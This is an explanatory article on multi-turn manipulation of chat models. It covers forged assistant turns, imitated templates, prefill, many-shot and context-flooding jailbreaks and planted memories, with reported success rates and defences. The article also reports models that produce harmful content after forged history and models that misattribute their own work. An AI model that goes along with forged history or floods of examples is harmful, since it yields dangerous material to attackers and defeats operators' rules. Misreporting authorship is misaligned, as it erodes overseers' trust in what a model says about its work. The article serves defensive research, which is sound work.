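# Multi-Turn Manipulation of Chat Models and How to Defend Against It

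## How a chat model receives its conversation and who can write to it

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on chat models, as do many support assistants on company websites. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, and companies that build on them add their own rules, such as a limit on the refunds an assistant may promise. Multi-turn manipulation is the attempt to get around these restrictions through the conversation's history. An attacker may invent earlier messages, bury the rules under a lot of text, approach a forbidden request in small steps, or leave a note that the model will read in a later conversation.

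These attacks are possible because of how a chat model receives its conversation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that each request in a long dialogue is an isolated interaction, and the model starts anew every time. It appears to remember earlier messages because software sends them again with each request. The full text the model receives is the transcript: system instructions, user messages, the model's own earlier replies and any results from tools such as a database search. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply.

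### How messages become one text

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are word pieces. Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates*, its guide for developers, that this stays true after chat training, in which the developer takes a base model already trained on a huge body of text and trains it further on text in the form of messages. A chat template therefore turns the list of messages into one sequence, using markers that join the messages and label who said what.

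The labels are called roles. The system role marks instructions on how the model should behave and usually comes first. The user role marks the user's messages, and the assistant role marks the model's replies. Models that use tools often have another role for the tools' output. The template typically puts markers around each message, and for most models it adds a final marker that opens the assistant's reply. Hugging Face warns that without this final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

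Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on its website. In the first turn, a customer asks where her order is. The model looks it up with a tool and replies that the parcel leaves the warehouse tomorrow. In the second turn, she asks whether the parcel could go to the office address on her account, and the model replies that the shop can redirect it for free until it leaves. In the third turn, she types only "Then do that, please."

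Those four words are useless on their own, so the shop's software sends the whole conversation as one text in nine parts. The shop's system instructions come first, followed by the customer's first question, the model's request to the order database, the database's answer and the model's first reply. The customer's second question, the model's second reply and the four words come next. The last part is the marker that opens the assistant's next reply, and the model continues from there.

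The customer typed three of the nine parts, the model produced three, and the shop, the database and the template supplied one each. Nothing in the text proves who wrote which part. If someone replaced the second reply with an offer of a full refund, "do that" would refer to the refund, and the model would receive the same text as if it had made the offer itself. It has no memory of its own to check the text against. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that if a model is given the same final message after two different histories, the probabilities of its possible replies will differ. A model needs to use the history this way to hold a conversation, so a defender can't simply train it away.

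Roles also carry authority. In explaining its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), OpenAI describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one when they conflict. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the same ordering for models in general, and add that models should treat tool output as information, not as commands. An attacker therefore gains more from being able to write system text than user text.

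The labels are less binding than the fields of a database. Wei and colleagues argue that a model infers the history from its meaning instead of strictly parsing the markers as a program would. The model may therefore treat text that only resembles the template as part of it. Providers can reject messages that contain the real markers, as OpenAI was already doing when Wei and colleagues wrote, but that filter misses markers the attacker makes up.

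Switching to a secret template is not an easy defense either, because it can make the model worse at following instructions. Meng and colleagues moved Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, to another model's template by retraining it on 10,000 prompts. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 41.2 to 28.8. This result comes from one small model and a single pass over the data, so the size of the drop may be different for other models.

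The transcript grows with every turn, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, counted in tokens, is called the context window. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state counts the reply and the model's hidden reasoning against the same limit. Its example is GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a window of 128,000 tokens, of which a reply could take up at most 16,384. Many applications start leaving out parts of a conversation long before it reaches the limit. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to store the messages in their own application and select the relevant ones for each call. The model therefore often receives an edited history, even when nobody is tampering with it.

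### Three things that people call "stateless"

Engineers apply the word "stateless" to three arrangements with quite different consequences for security.

"Stateless" most often describes a provider's server that doesn't keep the conversation between requests. An API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its API as stateless by default, which means the developer's software (the client) sends the full conversation with each request. This client-held history can be forged because the server has no copy to check it against. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) identified this trust in the client as the weakness behind their attack, which worked on nearly every model they tried. With server-held history, the provider stores the transcript and accepts only new messages.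 Microsoft's blog post on the same attack, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), reports that most providers at that time relied on the client, while ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot kept the conversation on their servers. OpenAI and Anthropic now also offer API customers a server-held option, though Anthropic's is still in beta.

When the server stores the conversation history, it assembles the transcript in place of the developer's application, but the model still has no memory of earlier turns. OpenAI still bills developers for all the earlier input tokens when they continue a stored chain of responses, which suggests that the server now resends the history to the model.

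Some applications, such as translation boxes and some question-and-answer pages, answer each message alone, with no earlier turns. This prevents forged history, because the application has nowhere to put an earlier turn, but it also means the model couldn't tell what the customer's "Then do that, please" refers to. A user can still paste an invented dialogue into the message, but the model receives it as user text, without a genuine assistant label.

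The word also describes a safety filter that checks one message at a time. It misses slow attacks because no single message contains anything forbidden. An article from the computing association USENIX gives an example based on Crescendo, a well-known attack that escalates gradually. Four requests, each harmless by itself, lead a model from summarizing a fringe position to writing a persuasive article that it would probably refuse to write if asked outright. Catching such an attack requires evaluating the whole conversation, for example with a conversation monitor, a separate classifier that scores all the messages together.

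These properties vary independently. A service may keep the history on its own server, which prevents forged turns, but still filter each message separately, which misses gradual escalation. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's assurance that "the system is stateless" unless the vendor specifies which part is stateless.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. The user is the attacker, and the provider or the public bears the harm. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. Here the user is usually the victim. For example, she might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send her files to a stranger.

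Researchers don't all define prompt injection the same way. Ye and colleagues use the term whenever low-privilege text gains the authority of a higher role, so they include users who imitate system instructions or fake the assistant's earlier replies. A defender who compares figures from different papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

A one-shot attack is a jailbreak or prompt injection that arrives in a single message and makes no use of earlier turns. An attack can use a single request without being one-shot. Microsoft's testing tool for forged history calls the model only once, so Microsoft classifies it as "single turn", but it is an attack on the history because it depends entirely on an invented assistant reply included in that call.

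The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge, either a person or another model, counts as having produced the forbidden result. Two choices behind this percentage can change it a great deal.

Studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Russinovich and Salem ran their attack five times on each task and counted the task as a success if any run worked. If a single run succeeds 20% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, which makes the same attack on the same model look more than three times as strong. Meng and colleagues give their headline rates after ten queries, whereas Ye and colleagues allow one message and no retries, so comparing the published percentages doesn't show which attack is stronger.

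Researchers also have to choose what counts as a successful attack. A judge that only checks for refusals will count a rambling or useless answer as a success. Meng and colleagues also require the reply to do what the harmful request asked for. Russinovich and Salem had people verify every output, which is slow but hard to criticize.

### Who can write which part of the transcript

An attacker's options depend first on which parts of the transcript they can write to. The transcript can also include persistent memory, notes that a system stores after one conversation and loads into later ones.

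| Attacker's position | User text | Assistant turns | System instructions | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-chat user | Yes | Imitation only, unless the browser holds the history | Imitation only | Indirectly, through what the user tells the model |
| API customer | Yes | Yes, under client-held history | Yes | Yes, if the customer's own software keeps it |
| Author of a document the model reads | No: the text comes in as a tool result or attachment | Imitation only | Imitation only | Indirectly, if the model saves notes on what it read |
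| Someone who reached an earlier session | Yes, in that session | Only by editing the saved record | Only if the saved record includes them | Yes |

Wei and colleagues describe the difference between the top two rows. An API customer can set the chat history directly, while a web-chat user can only type an imitation of that history into the message box and hope that the model takes it as real. Meng and colleagues make the same distinction and extend it to system instructions.

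*Message Formats & History*, a guide for people who build chat components for websites, recommends that the browser send only the new message when the server keeps the session, and the full history when it doesn't. In the second design, the transcript passes through the visitor's own machine, so a visitor who knows how to alter a web request can rewrite the assistant's turns as freely as an API customer can, and the site's owner may not know. This is one developer's guide, so it shows that the design exists but not how common it is.

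Most API customers are the businesses that run the chat systems, but a customer can also be an attacker. The shop in the example above is a customer, and it is entitled to write the system instructions; OpenAI's *Compact a response* lists a field for them. But the provider doesn't know its customers, and any of them might want dangerous material from the model. The provider therefore defends its safety rules against customers, just as the shop defends its refund policy against visitors. People who run an openly released model on their own hardware control the whole transcript, and Russinovich and Salem concede that storing the history on a provider's server offers no protection against them.

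A document's text enters the conversation when the model or the user fetches it, so the document's author needs no direct access. The text's label may only weakly separate it from the user's own words. In the request format specified in Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the developer's software returns a tool's result inside a user message, in a block labeled as a tool result.

"Someone who reached an earlier session" covers a colleague at an unlocked laptop, a thief with a password and an intruder who can write to the database of saved chats. The intruder may be able to change the operator's rules as well as the chats. Pydantic, which publishes a library for building AI agents, tells developers that the library does not generate a new system prompt when they pass in a saved history, on the assumption that the history already includes one. An application that restores its chats this way takes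 the operator's rules from the saved record, which the intruder can edit.

The four families of attack need different positions.

Fabricated history consists of earlier turns, or claims about earlier turns, that an attacker invents and presents to the model as real. It works best for attackers who can write assistant turns: API customers, visitors whose browsers hold the conversation history, and intruders who can change the saved records. An ordinary web-chat user, or the author of a document the model reads, can try a weaker version by imitating past turns in their own text.

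Context flooding fills the context window so that examples or bulk text outweigh the safety rules or push them out. It requires a lot of text but no special access. A web-chat user can paste a long message if the site allows it, and a document's author can make the document long. API customers have the most room, since Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 messages in one request.

In gradual escalation, an attacker moves from harmless requests to a forbidden one in small steps, each building on the model's previous reply. The attacker only needs to be able to send several messages. Every turn in the transcript is genuine, so neither storing the history on the server nor checking it for tampering will reveal the attack.

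To plant a persistent memory, an attacker needs a way to write to storage that outlasts the conversation. Someone with access to an earlier session can do this, and so can the author of a document that the model read and saved a note about during that session. The victim's later conversation may include the note even though the attacker takes no part in it.

### Why providers let customers edit the history

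Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude. Although so much depends on the assistant's turns, providers have good reasons to let others write them.

Developers can write assistant turns themselves to give the model worked examples. A shop that wants short, polite answers in a fixed format can open the transcript with a few invented exchanges in which the assistant answers that way. The model will tend to continue the pattern, and no one is deceived.

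When a customer starts a chat on a laptop and continues it the next day on a phone, the application has to restore the session by loading the old messages into a new request. Applications can use OpenAI's stored conversations for this across sessions and devices, and developers who keep their own records can use Pydantic's saved histories in a similar way.

Users can also correct earlier messages. If the customer mistypes her order number, she can go back, fix it and continue from that point. Snowflake's *Use threads with the Cortex Agent REST API* explains that in the data company's agent service, two different user messages can follow the same reply, and each starts its own branch. The transcript a model receives on one branch omits the other, even though both happened. Snowflake also condenses the older turns of a long thread into a summary, and Anthropic lets its customers request a summary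 and send it in place of the original messages. The transcript then begins with text that neither the user nor the assistant wrote as part of the conversation.

Anthropic used to let developers write the opening words of Claude's next reply, a technique known as prefill, but Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation normally reject requests that try it. The restriction applies only to an assistant message at the end of the transcript. These models still accept earlier assistant messages written by developers, whether they are worked examples or forgeries.

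## Checking whether earlier turns are genuine

An attacker can fabricate conversation history in three ways, which differ in the access they require and the trace a defender can find afterwards. Suppose a customer of the shop in the example above wants a refund that the shop's rules don't allow.

A customer can falsely claim that the assistant agreed to a refund earlier. Anyone who can send a message can do this. A model that receives the whole conversation can contradict her, because the transcript contains no assistant turn agreeing to the refund. It can't do so if the application has trimmed or summarized the older turns, or if she refers to a chat on another day, but the shop's staff can still check the log.

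She can also type a short dialogue between a customer and an assistant into the message box, in which the assistant promises the refund. These imitation turns need no special access either, as long as the box accepts enough text. The log then shows a single user message containing what looks like a chat. This evidence is ambiguous, because honest customers also paste old chats into support windows.

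An attacker who has API access, or whose browser holds the conversation history, can replace an assistant turn in the list of messages sent to the API. The replaced turn has the same label as a real reply, so the transcript contains no trace of the change. The only evidence is a mismatch with a separate record of what the model produced, so the usual remedies are to keep the history on the server and to sign replies cryptographically. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because developers also write assistant turns as worked examples.

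### How well forged turns have worked

The Context Compliance Attack is one of the simplest attacks that use replaced turns. Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft gave each model a conversation on a sensitive subject that included an invented assistant reply. In that reply, the assistant discussed the subject and offered to provide the restricted details. The user then accepted the offer.

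They tried 11 tasks, ranging from a profane rant about inflation to instructions for a pipe bomb, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other developers. They ran each task five times and counted it as a success if any trial produced the restricted content. All the models were vulnerable except Meta's two Llama 2 models, which resisted every task.

Under this counting rule, a model that complied in only one run in twenty would still be counted as failing two or three of the eleven tasks on average. Five refusals in a row are also weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row. However, Russinovich and Salem report that the attack succeeded on the first trial for most tasks, which suggests that the underlying success rates were often high.

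The newest models in the test, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment on models released in 2026, so the result may or may not still hold for current systems.

A defender against imitation turns also has to check whether the model treats the invented dialogue as part of its history. Wei and colleagues devised a measure for this in 2024, called the response retrieval rate. They gave a model one real exchange, followed by a user message containing a second, invented exchange, and then asked it to repeat its most recent reply word for word. If it repeated the invented reply, it had treated the injected text as its own.

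Models often paraphrase, so Wei and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's answer *a* and a message *m*. Writing T for the set of tokens in a text, the score is

S(a, m) = |T(a) ∩ T(m)| / |T(m)|

A test counts as a successful injection if the invented reply scores above 0.5 and the real reply scores below 0.5. The response retrieval rate is the share of tests that meet both conditions.

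For example, suppose the invented reply has 20 different tokens and the real reply has 16. The model's answer contains 17 of the invented reply's tokens and 4 of the real reply's. The scores are 17/20 = 0.85 and 4/16 = 0.25, so the test counts. If the answer had repeated both replies, with scores of 0.85 and 0.75, the test would not count, because it wouldn't show which reply the model treated as its last. If 92 of 100 tests count, the response retrieval rate is 92%.

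Wei and colleagues reached that rate on Llama-3-8B with the best imitation format their automated search found. The best formats reached 98% on GPT-3.5, 99% on Google's Gemma-2-9B and 82% on InternLM-7B, an open Chinese model. Markers borrowed from other model families often worked as well, though Llama 2's markers scored only 1% on Vicuna-13B, an open model built on Llama 2. The rates include only pairs of exchanges that the model could handle with a properly formatted history.

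Getting a model to accept an invented turn is easier than getting it to break its rules. Wei and colleagues added a forged acceptance by the assistant to a crude attack that tells the model to ignore its instructions. The success rate rose from 2% to 66% on Vicuna-7B and from 1% to 83% on InternLM-7B, but stayed at 1% on Llama-3-8B and 0% on Llama-2-13B. Replacing the sensitive words in the request with neutral placeholders worked much better on the two Llama models. That attack alone succeeded 84% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 68% on Llama-2-13B, and adding the forged acceptance raised the rates to 96% and 93%.

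The study's headline result, a success rate of up to 97% on ChatGPT, also comes from adding forged history to another attack. The study searched replies for refusal phrases such as "sorry" and counted any reply without one as a success. When GPT-4 judged the replies for harmful content instead, success rates were less than 6 percentage points lower on average and at most 15 points lower.

Meng and colleagues' Dialogue Injection Attack (2025) also combines forged turns with other techniques. It uses invented system instructions, invented exchanges in which the assistant accepts them, and a poor first answer that the user asks the assistant to improve. The attack rewords a request after each failure, and within ten queries it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 82% to GPT-4o. The requests came from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions.

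The attack succeeded less often with a single query, though the rate depended on the judge. According to LlamaGuard-2, a safety classifier from Meta, the stronger version succeeded 65% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 53% on GPT-4o. With its successor, LlamaGuard-3, as the judge, the rates were 80% and 74%. The attack also relied heavily on the forged system instructions on some models. When Meng and colleagues removed them from the other version of the attack, its success rate fell from 57% to 1% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 91% to 87% on Gemma-2-9B.

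Llama 2's resistance to the Context Compliance Attack looks less impressive beside these results. Dialogue Injection succeeded on under 3% of single queries to Llama-2-7B when it put the harmful request directly into the conversation, but on 47% when it hid the request behind a word-substitution exercise. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their placeholders on the larger Llama-2-13B. This suggests that the model reacts to harmful words in its input, and provides no evidence that it detected the fabricated history.

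Filters that concentrate on the latest message also have trouble detecting forged history. Meng and colleagues took prompts that had already succeeded against Gemma-2-9B and ran them through OpenAI's moderation service, which passed every prompt from one version of the attack. They attribute this to the final message, which only asks the assistant to improve on its previous response.

An attacker can take forged replies from another model instead of writing them by hand. Hao, Li and colleagues did this in *CHASE* (AAAI 2026). They led Qwen1.5-72B, which they had found relatively easy to jailbreak, through a four-turn conversation until it produced harmful content. They then loaded that conversation into a different model as if it were that model's own history and asked for a more detailed example. On AdvBench, this succeeded for 95.2% of requests to GPT-4o, which had refused all of them when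 asked directly. A response counted as harmful only if two automated judges and at least three of five human specialists agreed that it was, a stricter standard than in most of this research.

Hao and colleagues prepared up to six histories per request and tried them one after another, so the 95.2% is not a single-attempt rate. The attack took between two and three queries on average. All the target models date from 2024 or earlier.

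Hao and colleagues also tested defenses. They added a reminder to every user message that the model must refuse unsafe requests, including those that arrive through the conversation history. This cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 95.2% to 12.3%. They argue that commercial providers rarely use such rules because they make models less useful, but GPT-4o's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell only from 51.3 to 49.7. A separate LlamaGuard filter did worse on both safety and usefulness. The attack still succeeded 78.1% of the time, and GPT-4o became noticeably worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. However, Hao and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the defenses, and an attacker who knew about the reminder could design the history around it.

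### Why models go along with turns they never wrote

One explanation is that models learn role labels as cues, and nothing in the model enforces them as boundaries. Ye and colleagues tested this in open models using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on the same ordinary web text wrapped in each role's markers, so the probes could only learn the effect of the markers.

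Ye and colleagues then ran the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out private reasoning before it answers, as it processed a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe rated the reasoning as 85% likely to be the model's own. The figure was 83% with no markers and 85% when they put the entire conversation inside a user message, so the rating depended more on the style of the text than on how it was labeled.

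Attackers can exploit this. Ye and colleagues appended invented reasoning, written in the target model's style, to harmful requests and sent each one as a single user message. The models had complied with at most 4% of the requests under standard tests. With the forged reasoning, success rates were above 80% for o4-mini and the gpt-oss models and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 family. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Success fell from 61% to 10% when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target's style.

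This is strong evidence about imitation, but it can't fully explain replaced turns. A replaced turn has a genuine assistant label on text the assistant didn't write, so the label is wrong even though the model reads it correctly.

A model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns may better explain why replaced turns work. Models learn from conversations in which speakers mostly stick to what they have said. When Wei and colleagues added two earlier replies in which the assistant agreed with statements that stereotype demographic groups, Vicuna's rate of agreement with such statements rose from 7% to 69%.

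Wei and colleagues also tested whether it matters who appears to have written the earlier replies. In one condition, the user openly asked the model to continue a dialogue that the user supplied. In the other, the same dialogue appeared as real chat history. The attack succeeded more often with the dialogue as real history on three of four models, with the largest gap on ChatGLM2-6B, where the success rate rose from 39% to 91%. On InternLM-7B it fell from 82% to 73%, which they attributed to that model's susceptibility to imaginative requests.

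Models' tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns has limits. When Hao and colleagues replaced their borrowed conversations with ones produced by two other attack methods, success on GPT-4o fell from 95.2% to 21.9% with one and 60.8% with the other. They found that the replacements were obviously harmful, and concluded that models tend to stay coherent but still refuse when they recognize harm. The replacements may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Wei and colleagues found a similar drop on Vicuna-7B, from 66% to 37%, when they added harmful examples to a forged acceptance.

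In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting* (2025), Du, Mo and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit this drop. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. They found that in successful multi-turn jailbreaks, the model's attention to harmful keywords was more dispersed, especially in the earlier replies. Obvious harmful keywords in the history would make that dispersal harder. They used the finding to build an attack that revises a fabricated history until the attention shifts, and it outperformed existing attacks on three models.

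Where a provider still allows prefilling, developers can write the opening words of the model's reply. They use this to fix the format of an answer, for instance by supplying the opening bracket of a data file. An attacker can use it to start the reply with agreement to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Drawing on earlier research by Qi and others, Meng and colleagues argue that this works because safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens of a reply. The model learns to begin with a refusal, so there is much less to stop it from continuing once the reply has begun with agreement.

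A web-chat user can't prefill a reply directly, so Meng and colleagues placed the agreeable opening in a forged earlier turn and asked the model to continue it. This version succeeded on 57% of single queries to Llama-3-8B but on none to its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect Meta had patched the weakness. Their other version, which makes the model work through a harmless exercise before the forbidden request, still succeeded on 65% of single queries to Llama-3.1-8B.

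They also measured the effect of delay directly. Putting about 100 words of harmless text before an agreeable opening made the opening more probable in two Llama models, even though the two didn't fit together. All this is what one would expect if safety training protects the beginning of a reply better than the rest.

The account doesn't by itself explain the Context Compliance Attack, in which the model writes its own reply from the first word and could still open with a refusal. Something in the forged turn has to make the refusal less likely, and consistency is the obvious candidate. The explanations can therefore complement each other, and a particular attack may depend on several of them.

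The best defense depends on why the attack works. If models identify roles by style, filtering out the real markers stops only part of the attack. On GPT-3.5, Wei and colleagues succeeded every time with formats borrowed from other models and 61% of the time with OpenAI's own markers, where most failures were requests that OpenAI rejected. They recommend checking messages for the pattern of a conversation instead of specific markers. If the problem is that models stay consistent with earlier turns, developers can train them on tampered histories to go back on an earlier agreement, as Wei and colleagues also propose. A model trained this way would not need to detect whether the agreement was genuine.

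### Can a model recognize words it did not write?

A model might also protect itself by noticing that an earlier reply isn't its own. Two studies from 2026 suggest that some models can do this, though not reliably enough to serve as a check.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all the answers, presented as its own replies. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

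A model could have this signal without being able to report it, so G. and Lindsey also tested whether the model could report it. Lindsey, of Anthropic, had earlier shown that models can detect and report concepts that researchers insert into their internal activity. In the new experiment, Llama-3.1-70B answered open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. In some runs, the researchers prefilled the first few words of the answer with a topic they had chosen. They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled the beginning.

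In five subject areas, the model gave the correct verdict of "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey tried eight areas and chose these five because short prefills reliably triggered detection there, so the range covers favorable cases.

The researchers then changed what the model had stored about the user's request so that it matched the prefilled topic. The probability of "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse change made the model deny having written its own answer at least once in each of the eight areas. The model apparently compares the reply with a plan it formed while reading the request. G. and Lindsey suggest that such a signal could become the basis of a defense against prefilled jailbreaks, but caution that their models were well behind the frontier and their prompts were simple.

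*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and included forged earlier turns. It avoided harmful subjects because a model that backs away from a forged reply about fraud may have noticed the forgery, or may be refusing to discuss fraud.

They used 1,527 harmless questions instead, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer every time. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite preference, as unfinished reasoning, the first roughly 25 words of a reply, or a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final answer. Finally, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of the earlier assistant text.

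Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the form. It never disowned text it had written. Wang and colleagues also report the result as a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, which is the average of the share of forgeries caught and the share of genuine text accepted. With no false alarms, a model that catches no forgeries scores 50%, and one that catches 35% scores (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5%. A balanced accuracy of 68% therefore means the model missed about two in three forgeries.

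Opus 4.5 flagged only about one in eleven complete forged turns, the form closest to fabricated history and the lowest rate in the range. It was better at ignoring them, returning to its own preference without recognizing the forgery in 28% of cases. In another 4%, it recognized the forgery but followed it anyway. A defender should measure recognition and resistance separately, as Wang and colleagues recommend, since a model can keep to its rules without knowing that anyone has tampered with the conversation.

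Detection depends heavily on how the model is asked. Under the strongest prompting tested, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the forged reasoning. Warning models in advance that someone might have inserted text also improved detection, but led them to disown more genuine replies.

Unless asked, models seldom mention that earlier turns have been replaced. In a separate experiment with 2,772 test items, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 remarked on the change, and they did so rarely. When the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced turns from original ones, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

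Models also disown replies for the wrong reasons. On transcripts of software tasks, Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failures. In one case, the test software had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a reason for its verdict. Its answers changed once the researchers removed the tags. A provider that rejected conversations based on such answers would turn away honest customers.

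Attackers can also manipulate the cues that a model uses to detect forgeries. Anthropic's models were much better at detecting forged reasoning after another model had reworded it, which suggests that they rely heavily on style. Forgeries that imitated examples of the target model's own replies were harder for it to detect, and an API customer can collect such examples by asking the model a few ordinary questions.

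## Limiting what a very long context can do

Context flooding can work in three ways, and each needs a different defense. Many examples of forbidden answers can teach a model to give another one. A large amount of ordinary text can weaken the influence of rules still in the transcript. When a conversation exceeds the application's length limit, the application may cut the rules or leave them out when it summarizes the conversation.

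A defender can start by checking the exact text the model received. If the shop's refund rule is missing, the application has removed it, and better safety training won't restore it.

### Many examples can teach a forbidden pattern

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes an attack that fills a prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges, usually written as forged assistant turns, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The attacker's real request comes at the end. On Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, the attack failed with five exchanges but worked consistently with 256, on tasks ranging from insulting users to producing violent and deceitful content.

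Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a plain-language account of the research, attributes this to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without further training. The shop's worked examples rely on the same ability.

Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

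P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples, and E is the average over many requests. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. A smaller value means the harmful reply is more likely. C sets how high the value starts, α sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the level it approaches but never goes below.

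Suppose that C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0. These values are invented for illustration.

| Examples (n) | 10 · n^(−0.5) | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

The last column is e raised to the negative of the middle column. Because the formula averages logarithms, it is a typical probability, not the exact share of attacks that succeed. A tester who stopped at four examples would see fewer than one harmful reply in a hundred and might conclude that the model was safe.

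Ordinary safety training and training on the attack itself, with up to ten examples per prompt, both raised C but left α largely unchanged. In the illustration, doubling C to 20 lowers the probability at four examples from 0.7% to about 0.005%, but the probability still rises to 54% at 1,024 examples. An attacker can offset the doubling by using four times as many examples, so doubling C is enough protection only if the context window is too small to hold them.

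A lasting fix would bring α close to zero or raise K. If K were 3, the probability could not exceed about 5%, however many examples the attacker supplied. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K during training either.

Lowering α may be hard without making the model less useful. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also improves with more examples, following the same kind of law. This suggests that the attack and ordinary learning from examples share a mechanism, though similar curves don't prove it. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger values of α, so the models that learned best from examples were the easiest to attack this way.

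Filtering out the usual role labels would not help much. Swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" left α about the same and seemed to make the attack slightly stronger. The examples didn't need to match the subject of the final request, as long as they were varied. Examples only about discrimination failed to produce deceptive content, while examples from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones.

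### Bulk text can weaken rules that are still there

An attacker may not need harmful examples. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined harmful requests with long, harmless passages on related subjects. They tested 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks, and used a classifier that counted an attack as successful only if the reply fulfilled the request. The success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

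On Mistral-7B, the success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%, even though the model refused less often. The long text apparently made the model worse at both refusing the request and carrying it out.

In prompts of about 20,000 tokens, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B also worked best with the request at the beginning and became steadily less successful as it moved toward the end. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because refusals in safety training come immediately after requests, and seldom thousands of words later. They recommend that applications put the user's request after any long document. This adds no tokens, but the application has to know which part is the request, and a customer who pastes both into one message box decides the order.

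They also found that filler on a related subject worked far better than random web page code. They think this is because relevant text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, while irrelevant text draws little attention. They compared the two kinds of filler only on Llama-3.1-8B.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached a different conclusion. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, with up to 128,000 tokens of preceding text. On the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs worked at least as well as harmful ones. Meaningless placeholder text and a single harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times also matched or beat the harmful examples.

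The two studies' findings therefore conflict on whether filler has to be relevant. They also conflict on position, since Kim and colleagues placed the harmful request at the end, where Shah and colleagues found it least dangerous.

A difference in the prompts may explain part of this. Most of Kim and colleagues' experiments began with an instruction designed to get the model to break its rules. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the text approached its maximum length. Meaningless text may therefore help another jailbreak succeed without doing much by itself. Neither group tested the other's arrangement, so this remains a guess. Until someone does, defenders shouldn't assume that irrelevant text is harmless or that a request at the end is safe.

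Kim and colleagues' results also don't fit a smooth power law. With the malicious instructions, attack success first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Total length mattered more than the number of examples. The conflict between the two groups' results may be partly due to what they measured. Anil and colleagues mainly tracked the probability of chosen harmful replies, while Kim and colleagues counted the harmful replies that models wrote. Testing a system only with very short and very long inputs could miss lengths in between at which attacks succeed more often.

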